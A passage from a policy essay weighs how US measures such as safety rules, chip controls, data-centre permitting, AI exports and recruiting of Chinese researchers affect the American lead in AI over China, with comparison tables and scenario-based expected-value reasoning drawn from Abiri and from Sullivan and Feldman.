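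The arithmetic is right, but the training cost of GPT-6 is a weak point. If a training run cost $2.5 billion, the tests would add 1%, the tenfold allowance would raise that to 10%, and the lead would shrink by two to four weeks. Treating delay as a money cost is also risky, because a mandatory 30-day review before training could shorten the lead by the full 30 days, however small its budget. A review before release would shorten it less, because the developer could keep working on its next model. OpenAI's two-week pause of some of its training in 2026 was already longer than Astral Codex Ten's estimate, although no law required the pause.

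The estimate also excludes stronger measures, such as letting the government block a model's release or halting development. If AI made research ten times as fast, each week of delay would lose ten weeks of progress at today's pace. That is the best argument against slow procedures, but an unsafe system would also be most dangerous then.

Some safety rules could even lengthen the lead. SB 53 requires developers to report how they protect their models' weights from theft, and chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle. Astral Codex Ten expresses more concern about rules for the users of AI. Colorado's 2024 AI Act required schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI in their decisions to check every year for discrimination. A large developer can afford a few more tests, but a small business might decide not to use AI. Such rules may prevent unfairness, but they slow adoption,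 where China has its best chance of leading.

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, goes further than Astral Codex Ten. He calls the belief that countries must give up safety oversight to win the race the "Regulation Sacrifice" and rejects the three assumptions behind it.

He argues that deregulation doesn't bring a lasting lead, because the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. But a smaller percentage gap doesn't necessarily mean that Chinese models are fewer months behind. He also argues that rules don't slow innovation much, and credits environmental standards with helping to create the carmakers Tesla and BYD. He cites a review which found that environmental regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness. That finding is better evidence that good rules do little harm to competitiveness than that they speed companies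 up.

Abiri's last objection is that deregulation makes a country less secure even if it speeds up AI. He expects it to bring more AI-generated propaganda, easier access to biological weapons and, eventually, AGI that nobody can control. The objection is persuasive on biological weapons, because an American model that helps a terrorist endangers Americans whoever leads the race. It is less complete on loss of control, because American rules would not restrain a Chinese developer. His title refers to how each country's deregulation encourages the others to follow.

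### Building, exporting and recruiting

Construction rules affect the race more than safety rules do. If faster permits for data centres and power plants helped the United States double its compute, its lead in models would grow by roughly four to seven months. But all of that gain would come from faster American progress in AI, so any dangers would also arrive sooner.

Selling American AI abroad mainly builds a lead in adoption and world markets. It conflicts with export controls, because a Malaysian company that needs a licence for Nvidia chips has more reason to consider Huawei. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up worldwide licensing. The Trump administration declined to enforce it after protests from industry and allies, and repealed most of it in the November 2026 rule. Exempting American companies from the new licence requirements for five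 countries reduces the conflict, but favours American owners over local ones.

Recruiting Chinese researchers slows China and speeds up the US. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022 people from China made up 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions, a slightly larger share than Americans. Some recruits might pass secrets to Beijing, but driving researchers away can also help China. The rocket scientist Qian Xuesen, who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, lost his US security clearance during the anti-communist campaigns of the 1950s and later led China's missile programme.

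The table compares the measures. Its figures in months are rough, and they cannot be added together because Chinese companies could replace one source of compute with another.

| Measure | Effect on US lead in models | Speed of AI overall | Safety | Threat to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping chip smuggling | 2 to 5 months | Little change | Better if the US uses the time | High |
| Ending remote access | 1.5 to 3 months at most | Little change | Better if the US uses the time | High |
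| Controls on chipmaking machines | Small now, larger later | Little change | Better if the US uses the time | Very high |
| Protection from theft and copying | Unknown, perhaps large | Slightly slower | Better | Low |
| Doubling US compute | 4 to 7 months | Faster | Worse | Moderate |
| Dropping the 2025 safety proposals | Days, perhaps weeks | Slightly faster | Worse | Low |
| Selling American AI abroad | Mostly indirect, through revenue | Slightly faster | Depends on the models sold | Moderate |
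| Recruiting Chinese researchers | Unknown | Faster | Depends on their work | Moderate |

Dropping the safety proposals is the worst of these options, because it gives up protection and adds very little time to the lead. Protecting models is probably the best.

### Choosing without knowing the future

The value of most measures depends on facts that nobody knows yet. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, a Yale law student who built AI systems for the government, propose a way to choose measures anyway. Their essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), first published in Foreign Affairs, describes eight possible worlds, based on whether AI is heading for superintelligence or will level off, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing to the frontier.

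Sullivan and Feldman think the government should choose the world it thinks most likely, test each policy against it, and then check how much harm the policy would do in the other worlds. The next table applies their reasoning to several policies.

| Measure | Where it helps most | Where it helps least |
|---|---|---|
| A new Manhattan Project | Superintelligence is possible, copying is hard and China is racing | Most other worlds |
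| Chip controls | Copying is hard | China has good chips of its own or can copy without many chips |
| Protecting models | Superintelligence is possible and copying is hard | Rivals can copy whatever the US protects |
| Selling AI abroad widely | AI levels off | Superintelligence is possible, so wide access is dangerous |
| Defences against cyber and biological attacks | Copying is easy, so many groups get powerful AI | Useful in every world |
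| Managing risks with China | Superintelligence is possible | AI levels off, though misuse remains a danger |

An emergency project on the scale of the Manhattan Project depends on the most assumptions. Suppose, with invented values, that it would bring a benefit of 10 if all three conditions held and a loss of 4 otherwise. It would be worthwhile only if the probability of all three holding were above 29%. If the conditions were independent and each had an even chance, that probability would be 12.5%. A supporter would need to be about 66% confident of each condition to reach the 29% threshold.

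The conditions are probably not independent, since Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing if the United States reaches superintelligence. If superintelligence were 50% likely, copying were 50% likely to be hard and China were 90% likely to race, the probability of all three would rise to 22.5%, which is still too low. However, preparing such a project without starting it could be worthwhile. If preparation lost 0.5 in every world and gained 6 in the one that needed it, its expected value would be positive even at 12.5%.

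Sullivan and Feldman count sustaining American advantages over China as part of success. People who aim for a balance of power instead can use the same method. They would still favour better security, defences against attacks and modest safety rules, which help in most of the eight worlds and threaten China least. They would be warier of chip controls, but could accept them as something to trade away later, provided Beijing still wanted the chips.
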